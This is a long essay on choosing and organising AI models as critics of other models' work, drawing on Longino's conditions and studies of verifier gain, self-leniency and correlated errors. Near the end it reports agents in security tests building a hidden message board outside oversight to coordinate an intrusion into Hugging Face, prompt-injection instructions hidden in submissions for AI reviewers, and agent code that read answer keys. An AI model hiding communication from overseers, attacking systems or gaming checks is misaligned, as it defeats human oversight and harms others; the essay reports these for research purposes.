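#### The case against treating models as members of a community

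Longino's conditions apply to people who hold beliefs over time, accept standards and are accountable to others for meeting them. A language model's parameters normally stay the same during a conversation, so a good objection may correct one answer without preventing the same mistake the next day. This falls short of Longino's uptake condition, which requires a community's beliefs to change.

Training can produce a lasting change, as it did in DeepSeekMath-V2's checking model. That comes closer to uptake, but the developers decided what to criticise, which judgements to trust and when to train.

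Even within a conversation, a new answer is weak evidence of a changed belief. GPT-3.5 abandoned its correct answer to the yogurt problem although nobody had objected to it. A scientist who did this would look suggestible, and it would be odd to call the change uptake of criticism.

Scientists also have to answer for their results. If they mislead their colleagues, they risk losing their reputations, and with them grants and collaborations. A model can generate a promise to follow a standard, but it has no career to lose if it breaks that promise. Large research teams already have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla that when specialists with different methods work together, it can be unclear who can speak for the integrity of the whole study. A system of several models needs a person who can speak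 for the integrity of its combined work.

These objections may not be final. A system with permanent memory could record the criticism it has accepted and act on it later, which would weaken the objection about lasting beliefs. Memory alone would not make the system responsible for those beliefs.

#### Using the conditions as design requirements

Someone designing a review can use Longino's conditions as requirements without deciding whether a model is an inquirer. Claiming that it is one would require an account of how models hold beliefs, give reasons and take responsibility. The designer only has to claim that arrangements which help people find one another's hidden assumptions may also help a system of models and people find errors.

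Used this way, the conditions apply to the whole arrangement, including the models, the tools, the written record and the people in charge. The people supply much of what the models lack. They choose the goals, take responsibility for the outcome and can change the instructions or the training when the same error returns.

The reasons for some of the conditions also change when the critics are models. Longino's fourth condition requires inclusion, which scientists partly owe to other people. A designer would include another model because it may find errors the others miss. The reason to include the people affected by the work is different. A panel of models could all judge an answer correct while applying standards that ignore some of those people's needs, as in Kitcher's medical example.

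Longino also argues that agreement reached under the four conditions can qualify as knowledge. That conclusion does not carry over to models, because the analogy supports a way of looking for errors but does not justify accepting whatever several models agree on. Their agreement still needs to be checked against correct answers, test results or the judgement of people who know the subject.

A condition should become a design requirement only if it improves results enough to justify the compute it uses. According to Conti Lorenzo's summary of Longino's 1990 book, a community should encourage effective criticism as much as original research. For models, that might mean using as many calls for critique as for answers, but earlier experiments found that extra attempts are often a better use of those calls. A designer can test each condition by running the review with and without it, using equal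 compute, and comparing the repair and damage rates.

Some philosophers put less weight on discussion than Longino does. Goldman and others treat public knowledge as the sum of many individuals' sound judgements. Miriam Solomon thinks that a community can be rational even when its members are not, provided their biases are suitably distributed and the community accepts theories with empirical successes that no rival can match. A majority vote similarly combines separate judgements without any exchange of reasons, so it is a natural rival to critique. But if one critic has a good reason that most of the others have missed, a vote would discard it. Longino's approach does better in that case, provided the others can recognise a good reason when they see one.

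### One question for each condition

The four conditions leave a designer with four questions.

1. Venues: where can a critic object to the evidence, method and assumptions behind an answer as well as to the answer itself?
2. Uptake: what must happen after a correct objection, and who will notice if nothing changes?
3. Shared standards: what written standards decide whether an objection is relevant, and how can a critic challenge them?
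4. Tempered equality: which useful perspectives are missing, and what evidence of competence justifies giving one critic more weight than another?

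## Choosing a critic whose errors differ

A critic of a model's work could be the same model in a new conversation, a related model from the same developer, an unrelated model or a person. The critic must know the task well enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, and must make its mistakes in different places from the model it checks. Different mistakes aren't enough on their own, since a coin toss also errs in different places from a language model but is useless as a critic.

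### How much a checker adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compare checkers by a measure they call verifier gain. One model, the solver, answers a set of questions, and a checker accepts or rejects each answer. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy before checking. If the solver's accuracy is p, and the checker accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

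gain = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b] − p.

Suppose a solver gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers, or 540. If the checker also accepts 30 percent of the 400 wrong answers, or 120, then 81.8 percent of the 660 accepted answers are right, a gain of 21.8 points over the solver's 60 percent. If it instead accepts 60 percent of the wrong answers, or 240, then 69.2 percent of the 780 accepted answers are right, and the gain falls to 9.2 points.

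When a solver is right 90 percent of the time, a checker that accepts every answer is 90 percent accurate but has a gain of zero.

Verifier gain describes the answers the checker accepts, not whether the solver can replace the rejected ones. Lu and colleagues therefore tested it on all 144 pairings of 12 smaller models. Each solver kept answering until the checker accepted an answer or the solver had made ten attempts. Pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more, and gain and improvement matched more closely with ten attempts than with three.

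### Checking within and across model families

The full study covers 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine tests, including school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logical formulas, matrix multiplication, everyday knowledge and specialist science. The main comparison uses the 21 models that were trained further after pretraining. Each model reasoned in writing before judging its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families.

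Cross-family checking brought the largest gains, same-family checking smaller ones, and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker solvers to accept a wrong answer written by themselves or a model from their own family, and slightly less likely to accept one from another family.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something from self-checking. But a model that uses these phrases may not have corrected anything. Long and colleagues found that most of Qwen3-8B's rechecks only confirmed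 the earlier result.

Across 108 pairs of solvers and checkers from different model families, checkers accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when their own solutions to the same problems resembled the solver's. Training Qwen models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers but more useful for checking models from other families. Gains from checking were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

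The study is hard to read as advice to buy a critic from another company because it uses "family" to mean a series of models. Qwen2.5 checking Qwen3 counts as cross-family, for example, even though both come from Alibaba. In addition, the study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

The self-checking and cross-family figures also come from different solvers. A strong model has few errors to catch when it checks itself, and the models it checks from other families are mostly weaker. The checker in the example above, which accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, gains 21.8 points when the solver is 60 percent accurate but only 6.4 points when the solver is 90 percent accurate. Some of the cross-family advantage may therefore come from weaker solvers. A fairer comparison would give every checker the same wrong answers.

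### Whether models go easier on their own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for how lenient each checker was in general and how easily checkers accepted each model's errors.

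All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, depending on the model. A checker that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own. The judging took place in a new conversation with no names attached, so authorship labels and the answer's position in the conversation cannot explain the difference.

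A follow-up test by Jin and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a model is unlikely to reject an answer it would give again. When they hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it made the same error or a compatible one 79 percent of the time.

The results are less uniform in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* by Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), which tests how well critics find wrong steps in reasoning about sound recordings. It contains 3,872 chains of reasoning from six models, all of which also served as critics. Four scored lower when judging their own reasoning than when judging the other models' reasoning, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call self-blindness. The other two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, scored higher on their own.

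Self-blindness was greatest in Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open-weight critics in the study. This could be partly because strong models may make subtler mistakes, which any critic would find hard to see. The study did not adjust for this difficulty, although Jin and colleagues did in theirs. Still, a high score for criticising other models' work does not guarantee that a model can criticise its own.

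A model that answers questions well may still be a poor critic. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered the audio questions fairly well but scored only 42.1 as a critic, below the 46.4 of its smaller 3B version and not far above the 37.2 expected from random marking. The best critic also depended on the kind of error. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest total score, but Step-Audio-R1 was better at detecting when a model had misheard or misunderstood speech.

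### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model as the critic avoids a model's leniency towards its own work, but the two models may still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice would give a third, since each question had three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong option in 42 percent of such cases, against about 13 percent by chance.

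These chance figures assume that models choose evenly among the wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) objects that models favour options in certain positions, so some of the agreement may come from this bias rather than a shared misconception. The bias is still a shared error, but it may not carry over to questions without listed options.

Having the same developer was a poor guide to how similar two models' errors were. On the first leaderboard, when both models were wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often, after adjusting for accuracy. Agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Shared origins mattered more on the second leaderboard, where a shared company and a shared architecture together added about 14 points and the same increase in accuracy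 added about 5.

Outsiders also can't always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy directly. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

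similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A similarity score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the better models' mistakes overlapped more. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

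Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues point out that showing cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

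The pattern continues in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. At those rates, when one model is wrong, each of the others has about a 60 percent chance of being wrong too, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent.

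Again, sharing a developer made little difference to how closely two models' errors correlated. Among six leading models, including three versions of Gemini, errors correlated at 0.42 on average for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. The average across all pairs barely changed after adjusting for how difficult smaller models found each item. The study does not identify what causes the correlation.

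The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66 percent of the time, so they also made many more errors.

Even when models share errors, at least one of them may still be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The group therefore nearly always included a model that could have objected, though nothing showed in advance which one it was.

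### What shared errors cost

Suppose two critics each miss 40 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the errors get past both. If the second critic misses 70 percent of what the first missed, 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent, get past both. The second critic then catches an extra 12 percent of the errors instead of 24, half as many, even though its own miss rate is still 40 percent. The correlation between the two critics' misses in this case is 0.5, slightly lower than the one Hossain and colleagues measured among GPT, Claude and Grok on their task.

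A less able critic can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the first critic misses 40 percent of all errors. A strong candidate misses only 30 percent of all errors but 60 percent of those the first critic missed, so together they miss 24 percent. A weaker candidate misses half of all errors, but independently of the first critic, so that pair misses 20 percent.

This sum leaves out false alarms, which count against an outside critic under the accuracy rule just as they do in self-critique.

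### When the same model does just as well

In some tests, a different model was no better than the original at finding the original's errors. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labeled images and texts, then GPT-4o and five other models estimated how likely each label was to be wrong. People corrected the labels rated most likely to be wrong.

On one task, answering yes-or-no questions about medical scans, GPT-4o got about 283 of 940 labels wrong. Each critic could send 283 labels to a person. GPT-4o found 160 of its own errors, and the five other critics found between 149 and 170. Choosing 283 labels at random would have found 85.

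The differences were larger on other tasks. The table shows the share of wrong labels that each critic found when it could flag as many labels as there were errors. These shares are calculated from the study's counts of false alarms.

| Labelling task | Random choice | GPT-4o on its own labels | Best of five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models in photographs | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Emotion in short texts | 18% | 48% | 49% |
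| Irony in short texts | 34% | 39% | 53% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30% | 57% | 60% |

The last column makes the other models look better than they are, because it shows only the best of the five, chosen after the results were in. On the car photographs, Lin and colleagues also scored each critic across every possible amount of human review. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70.9 and GPT-4o 60.6, but the other four scored between 53.2 and 57.5. Replacing GPT-4o with another of these models at random would probably have given a worse critic.

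This is consistent with the finding that models are lenient with their own errors, which Jin and colleagues observed on datasets that included the same medical scans. They adjusted for each checker's general leniency, while *ACT as Human* compares the raw number of errors found. A capable model can be biased towards its own work and still find as many errors in it as a less capable outsider. GPT-4o also only had to rank its labels by how doubtful they were, and being equally lenient with every label wouldn't change the ranking.

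The best critic can also vary by type of error within one experiment. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the strongest outside reviewer found 58 percent of factual errors, compared with 48 percent for a fresh session of the same model, but it did worse on code when false alarms were also counted.

When two critics perform about equally well, cost may decide between them. For 50,000 images, Lin and colleagues estimated a cost of $600 with GPT-4o in both roles and $2,500 with a different critic running on rented hardware. Both figures include $400 for human corrections. Prices have changed since, but a gain of ten errors in 283 would still have to be worth the extra cost.

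### Testing candidates on the solver's answers

Lin and colleagues recommend having people label a small test set, then using the most accurate model as the solver and the second most accurate as the critic. This is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, since models that were better at solving also tended to be better at critiquing in their data. But ranking models by accuracy doesn't measure whether they share errors, and the evidence above suggests that the top two often do.

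A more direct test uses the solver's own answers on the actual task, marked right or wrong by a person or a reliable program. The solver first reviews these answers in a new conversation, and then each candidate reviews them with the same instructions. The share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that a candidate accepts determine its verifier gain for this solver. The most informative figure is the number of errors the candidate catches that the solver missed in its own review.

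Suppose the solver's review misses 50 errors. A related model from the same developer catches 10 of them and an unrelated model catches 25, with similar numbers of false alarms. The unrelated model is the better choice, even if the related one scores higher on a public leaderboard. If they catch 12 and 14 instead, the difference could easily be chance, and the cheaper model will do. Repeating the test is worthwhile when either the solver or the critic changes, because a new version may share more of the other's errors.

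### When a person adds something

People's errors may overlap with each other less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier work that puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Neither figure compares people with models, so how often a person shares a model's mistakes has to be measured on the task, as with any other critic.

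The reason to ask a person is clearer in matters of judgement. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with a person's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human rating correlated at about 0.65, so if one model rated an applicant higher than the person did, another probably would too. The human rating is not the only defensible one, but an employer can't use a second model to find out whether the first applies the firm's own criteria.

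People can also supply facts that even a more capable model would lack, such as what a client meant by an ambiguous request or what happened in an unrecorded meeting. But when a program can detect an error, it is usually cheaper and more consistent than a person.

When a person and a model review the same work, the person may be most useful for rejecting the model's bad objections. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist. Models have since become far better at code, so the balance of skill has shifted further in their favour.

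In the system of Lin and colleagues, the model decides what the person sees. This saves a great deal of work. For most of the datasets, classifiers trained on the partly corrected labels came within 2 points of the accuracy of those trained on human labels alone, with about 70 to 90 percent less human labelling. But a person can't correct an error that the critic never flags. On the medical scans, GPT-4o's review and the human corrections raised the accuracy of the labels from 69.9 to 86.9 percent, which left about 123 wrong labels that nobody had looked at. On most datasets, the labels became fully accurate only once people had reviewed all of them. (The study treats human labels as correct, so it can't show how many mistakes the people made.)

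To build their audio test, Zhao and colleagues had two models from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, mark each step of every reasoning chain. When the models disagreed, two people marked the reasoning independently, and a third settled any remaining dispute. People checked only a random sample of 200 chains from those on which the models agreed.

That sample is the part most worth copying, because errors that both models share occur only in cases where the models agree. Zhao and colleagues report that the two people agreed with each other on more than 95 percent of the error positions in it, and take this as a sign that the models' agreement was reliable. It would be more useful to know how often the people overturned a verdict on which both models had agreed. If this is rare, human time is better spent on the disputed cases. If it is common, the two models share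 too many errors to check each other, and a person or a different kind of critic should do more of the work.

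## Setting up the review and recording criticism

A capable critic may still miss an error if it sees too little of the work to check a claim, or if it reads the author's explanation first and accepts the same mistake. A correct objection helps nobody else if it disappears when the session ends. Longino's first condition, that a community needs recognised places for criticism, therefore involves deciding where the critic works, what it sees and who can read its objections later.

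### Ten ways to review the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* tests several of these choices on the 30 pieces from Song's earlier experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them in Korean: ten samples of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contains five planted errors: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in real use, something a reader could misunderstand and an omission.

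Claude reviewed its own work in four of the ten conditions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed it in the other six, each with and without the user's original request. Every condition covered all 30 pieces three times, for a total of 900 sessions. A program then matched the objections to the 150 planted errors.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Errors found | Objections matching a planted error | Combined score |
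|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | Everything | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | Everything and its first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | Request and work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
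| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

The share of objections that match planted flaws is low partly because the program counts an objection to a real but unplanted flaw as a false alarm. Only Claude's second review in the same conversation scored significantly differently from a fresh Claude session that saw just the work. GPT-5.4's lead of up to 3.7 points could be due to chance.

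The records of Claude's 360 sessions are incomplete because the session that ran these reviews copied the results into files without keeping the original output. In one run, 92 percent of the objections appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so nobody can confirm that Claude produced them. The study leaves out that run and treats Claude's other records as unverified. It also leaves out 14 failed calls to the other models. GPT-5.4 used a tool that could open files in its working directory, but no record shows which directory that was. Its objections never mention the answer files, but it may have had access to them.

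### Same conversation or fresh session

In the original conversation, the model already has the request, the constraints and the reasons for its choices. A fresh session lacks these but is cheaper, because the model has less to read. Song estimates about 5,000 tokens instead of 50,000 or more. A fresh session also avoids models' bias towards work that appears in their own turn.

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported a clear advantage for a fresh session over a single review in the same conversation, but that advantage did not hold up. Song had tested only the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 percent and the same conversation 25.7. In the second run, the same conversation scored higher, 28.6 to 25.0. Language may also have affected the scores, because the matching program compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, and many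 of the fresh reviews were in English while the same-conversation reviews were mostly in Korean.

If a second review is worth having, it seems better to run it in a fresh session than in the same conversation. But the comparison is a little unfair to the same-conversation review, because its prompt told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. That gave Claude a reason to leave out errors it had already reported.

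### The work alone or with the original request

A reviewer that has the request can check whether the work does what the user wanted. Without the request, it can't just check off requirements, so it has to judge whether the work makes sense by itself.

Withholding the request raised the combined score by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. The study did not test these differences for significance, and some depend on how it scores failed calls. If a failed call counts as a review that found nothing, Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points, and GPT-5.4 gains 0.9 instead of losing 0.2.

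The test plants errors in work that otherwise suits the request, so it can't measure the main benefit of showing reviewers the request. A tutorial could be accurate and consistent but explain the wrong tool, and a reviewer that saw only the tutorial would have no reason to object. The reviewer should therefore see the request whenever misunderstanding it is a real risk. If two reviews are feasible, one reviewer can see the request and the other can work without it.

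An outside model may also need information that the author took for granted. A keyword search classified 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms as caused by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to the author model did not exist. Giving reviewers current documentation might prevent some of these mistakes.

### With or without the author's reasoning

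The author's explanation can save a reviewer time, but it can also lead the reviewer to repeat the author's mistake. The UT Austin lecture *Models should verify each other* gives the example of a program that leaks stored data between customers. A user asks a coding model to fix the key that identifies each stored item. The model changes the key, adds a test, runs it and reports that the fix is correct. A reviewer that starts from this report may check only whether the change fits the diagnosis, not whether the leak has another cause.

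The lecture recommends giving a different model the review instruction, the acceptance criteria, a saved copy of the change and read-only access to the current files, but not the author's diagnosis. There is little direct evidence for withholding the diagnosis. *When Does a Second Model Help?* mentions an earlier pilot by Song with a worker, a verifier and a director. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and merely agreed with them.

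A reviewer can be given the evidence without the author's diagnosis. The steps of a proof are part of the work, and a reviewer often needs the data and code behind an experiment to check its result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed one another. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, whose referees at first read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

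When the editor read the code of three other submissions, it found a mismatch between code and claim in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) makes this kind of access routine by having a model from another family rerun each study from its records before the author revises the paper.

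### One round or several

A second round lets the reviewer ask questions and use the answers. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tried this with Claude on the same 30 pieces. After a first review, a fresh session reviewed the work again, under three conditions that varied how much it was told about the first round.

| Review | Errors found | False alarms per piece | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
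| One review | 52.9% | 5.2 | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 60.7% | 8.5 | 30.3% |
| Second review with questions only | 59.1% | 9.2 | 29.3% |
| Second review with the work only | 62.0% | 9.7 | 26.3% |

(These scores are higher than those in the first table because Song used a different matching program.)

The second round found a few more errors but added many more false alarms. The combined score exaggerates the harm because it also penalises repeated objections that a person could easily merge. Without the repeats, about 34 percent of the objections were correct after one review and 26 percent after a second review with questions and answers.

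Song attributes the false alarms to pressure on the reviewer to report something new after it has found the easy errors. That pressure doesn't explain the results when the second reviewer knew nothing about the first review. In that case, combining the two reviewers' lists of objections also combines their false alarms.

Questions and answers can also distract a reviewer. In a pilot, Claude was also prompted to verify the author's answers, and in one case three of its four new objections were about the answers instead of the work. A prompt that ruled out such objections reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

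Separate reviews avoid this distraction. Song ran three single reviews and kept only the objections that appeared in at least two of them. This scored 39.3 percent, less than two points above a single review, and took three times as many calls.

### Using the second review for a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* also compares ways of using two review calls. In the first run, a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 each saw only the work. Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7 percent.

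The 14-point difference is statistically significant, but it compares the best result from each type of pair, and results varied considerably between runs. Pairs of one Claude and one GPT-5.4 review found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces without a failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent.

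The benefit of an outside model may depend on the kind of work. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions (30.1 to 42.1 percent against 17.4 to 24.5 percent). But on a separate public set of errors in models' answers, reviews by two different models found only 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance.

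These comparisons of pairs count the errors found but ignore false alarms, and they match the number of calls but not the tokens used. Finding more errors doesn't guarantee better work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review detected the most errors but didn't significantly improve accuracy, and it rejected 35 percent of the correct answers.

### Issue trackers and code review

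Software teams already have places where criticism stays available after a task ends. In an issue tracker, people report problems with a program, and in a code review, they comment on a proposed change before the project accepts it. On a public project, almost anyone can usually open an issue, and everyone can read it. A company normally lets only its staff do either. Developers don't have to answer criticism unless the project requires it, for example by refusing changes until a reviewer approves them.

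AI reviewers can use the same venues. *Cross-Model Review*, a tool for coding agents, has a model from a different family review a change and can post the review as a comment tied to the exact version of the code. The review is advisory, so the authors can go ahead without answering it.

UT Austin's lecture describes a stricter procedure. The reviewer numbers its objections, and the author model must answer each one exactly once by making a change, disputing the objection, investigating it or acknowledging it. A missing or repeated number makes the response invalid. In the data-leak example, the reviewer objects that no test covers two customers with the same user number. The author model points to an existing test that covers this case and fails on the old code. The reviewer checks this evidence in the next round.

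A second round like this has a narrower purpose than the repeated searches in Song's experiment, because the reviewer checks a specific reply. The procedure also limits the number of rounds, and reaching the limit does not count as approval. If a serious objection remains at that point, the models pass the exact disagreement to a person.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers can also criticise each other's models in public. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in separate posts that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the assessments as simultaneous, so neither was a reply to the other.

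Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. OpenAI replied in general terms that the weaknesses mostly matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, released earlier that month. It also valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional situations, such as whistleblowing, which it had not prioritised.

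The findings were public, but only the two companies took part in the exercise. Each turned off some safeguards for the other's tests, which an ordinary critic could not have arranged. OpenAI's post doesn't mention any duty to respond to particular findings. It also warns against direct comparisons between the models, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

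### Conferences and journals with AI reviewers

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference with AI systems as both main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions. Human experts then reviewed the 79 highest-scoring papers, but not the other 174, without seeing the models' reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

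The organisers chose the critics and made all the papers and reviews public. They also ran a program that searched the web for every reference and posted a public notice about any it could not find. Only about 44 percent of the submissions had no suspect references. Bianchi and colleagues do not describe any stage where authors had to reply to a review or notice, but anyone can compare the reviews with the papers. In one case, Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only the favourable results.

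Later venues give AI agents more of the work. In March 2026, Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) introduced a shared space where agents publish ideas and challenge one another's claims. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, which has no editor-in-chief. To publish there, agents must earn credits by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Review panels combine different model families where possible. Authors can revise their papers, and every submission, review and decision goes into a public log.

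Human-run journals are changing too. The Alignment Journal, which opened for submissions in October 2026, pays and names its reviewers, publishes summaries of their reviews and uses language models in its editorial work (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026).

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system that keeps critics and authors further apart. About ten thousand research agents work in laboratories that compete for computing time. Sceptic agents can propose to replicate or refute a result, but they never exchange messages with its authors. The system records negative results as contributions and keeps all funded papers in a library.

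A laboratory reported a small gain from building a language model out of a smaller trained one, but its paper left open whether the smaller model's training should count towards the computing used. An independent laboratory counted that training and still found that the method needed about 30 percent less computing for the same quality. Other laboratories that tested the claim did not all agree, so the person in charge invited proposals for a study to settle it, and the dispute continues through new experiments instead of replies.

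Reviews by models can also be manipulated. Two Agents4Science submissions contained hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, and Torres mentions similar instructions hidden in the figures of published papers. A public record at least gives other readers a chance to find such instructions.

### What a private exchange between two models lacks

Two models can find errors through a private exchange, which may be enough for a routine task. But nobody outside the exchange can question an assumption the models share, notice an unanswered objection or learn from the errors.

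Before publishing *Cross-Context Review*, Song had two fresh Claude sessions review the draft. They found 25 errors, including wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. The published paper still said that fresh sessions had ranked first in all three runs, when they had in only one. Song found the mistake while reusing the saved records for later work and published a correction. *When Does a Second Model Help?* also credits Evgenii Arsentev's public review of its first version with prompting additions to the second.

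Criticism in a shared venue can also help authors whose work nobody has criticised yet. In the agent-run journal that Maier describes, the editor's warning about the three faulty submissions led another agent to check its own paper within two minutes. It found leaked answers in its test and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

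Adding more models to the exchange doesn't solve the problem if people can't read it. Asaria and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests turned a shared software cache into a lasting, hidden message board without human oversight. The agents set up mailboxes and veto rules there, and used the board to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

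A review record can be kept private if the work is confidential or if publishing a flaw before it is repaired would be dangerous. It should at least be available to someone who did not take part in the review and who can add an objection. That person needs the exact version of the work, the instructions and material each reviewer received, the reviewers' original output and the author's replies. A summary isn't enough. The output from Claude's sessions was missing, so when Song later doubted one run, there was nothing to check it against.

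## Agreeing on what counts as an error

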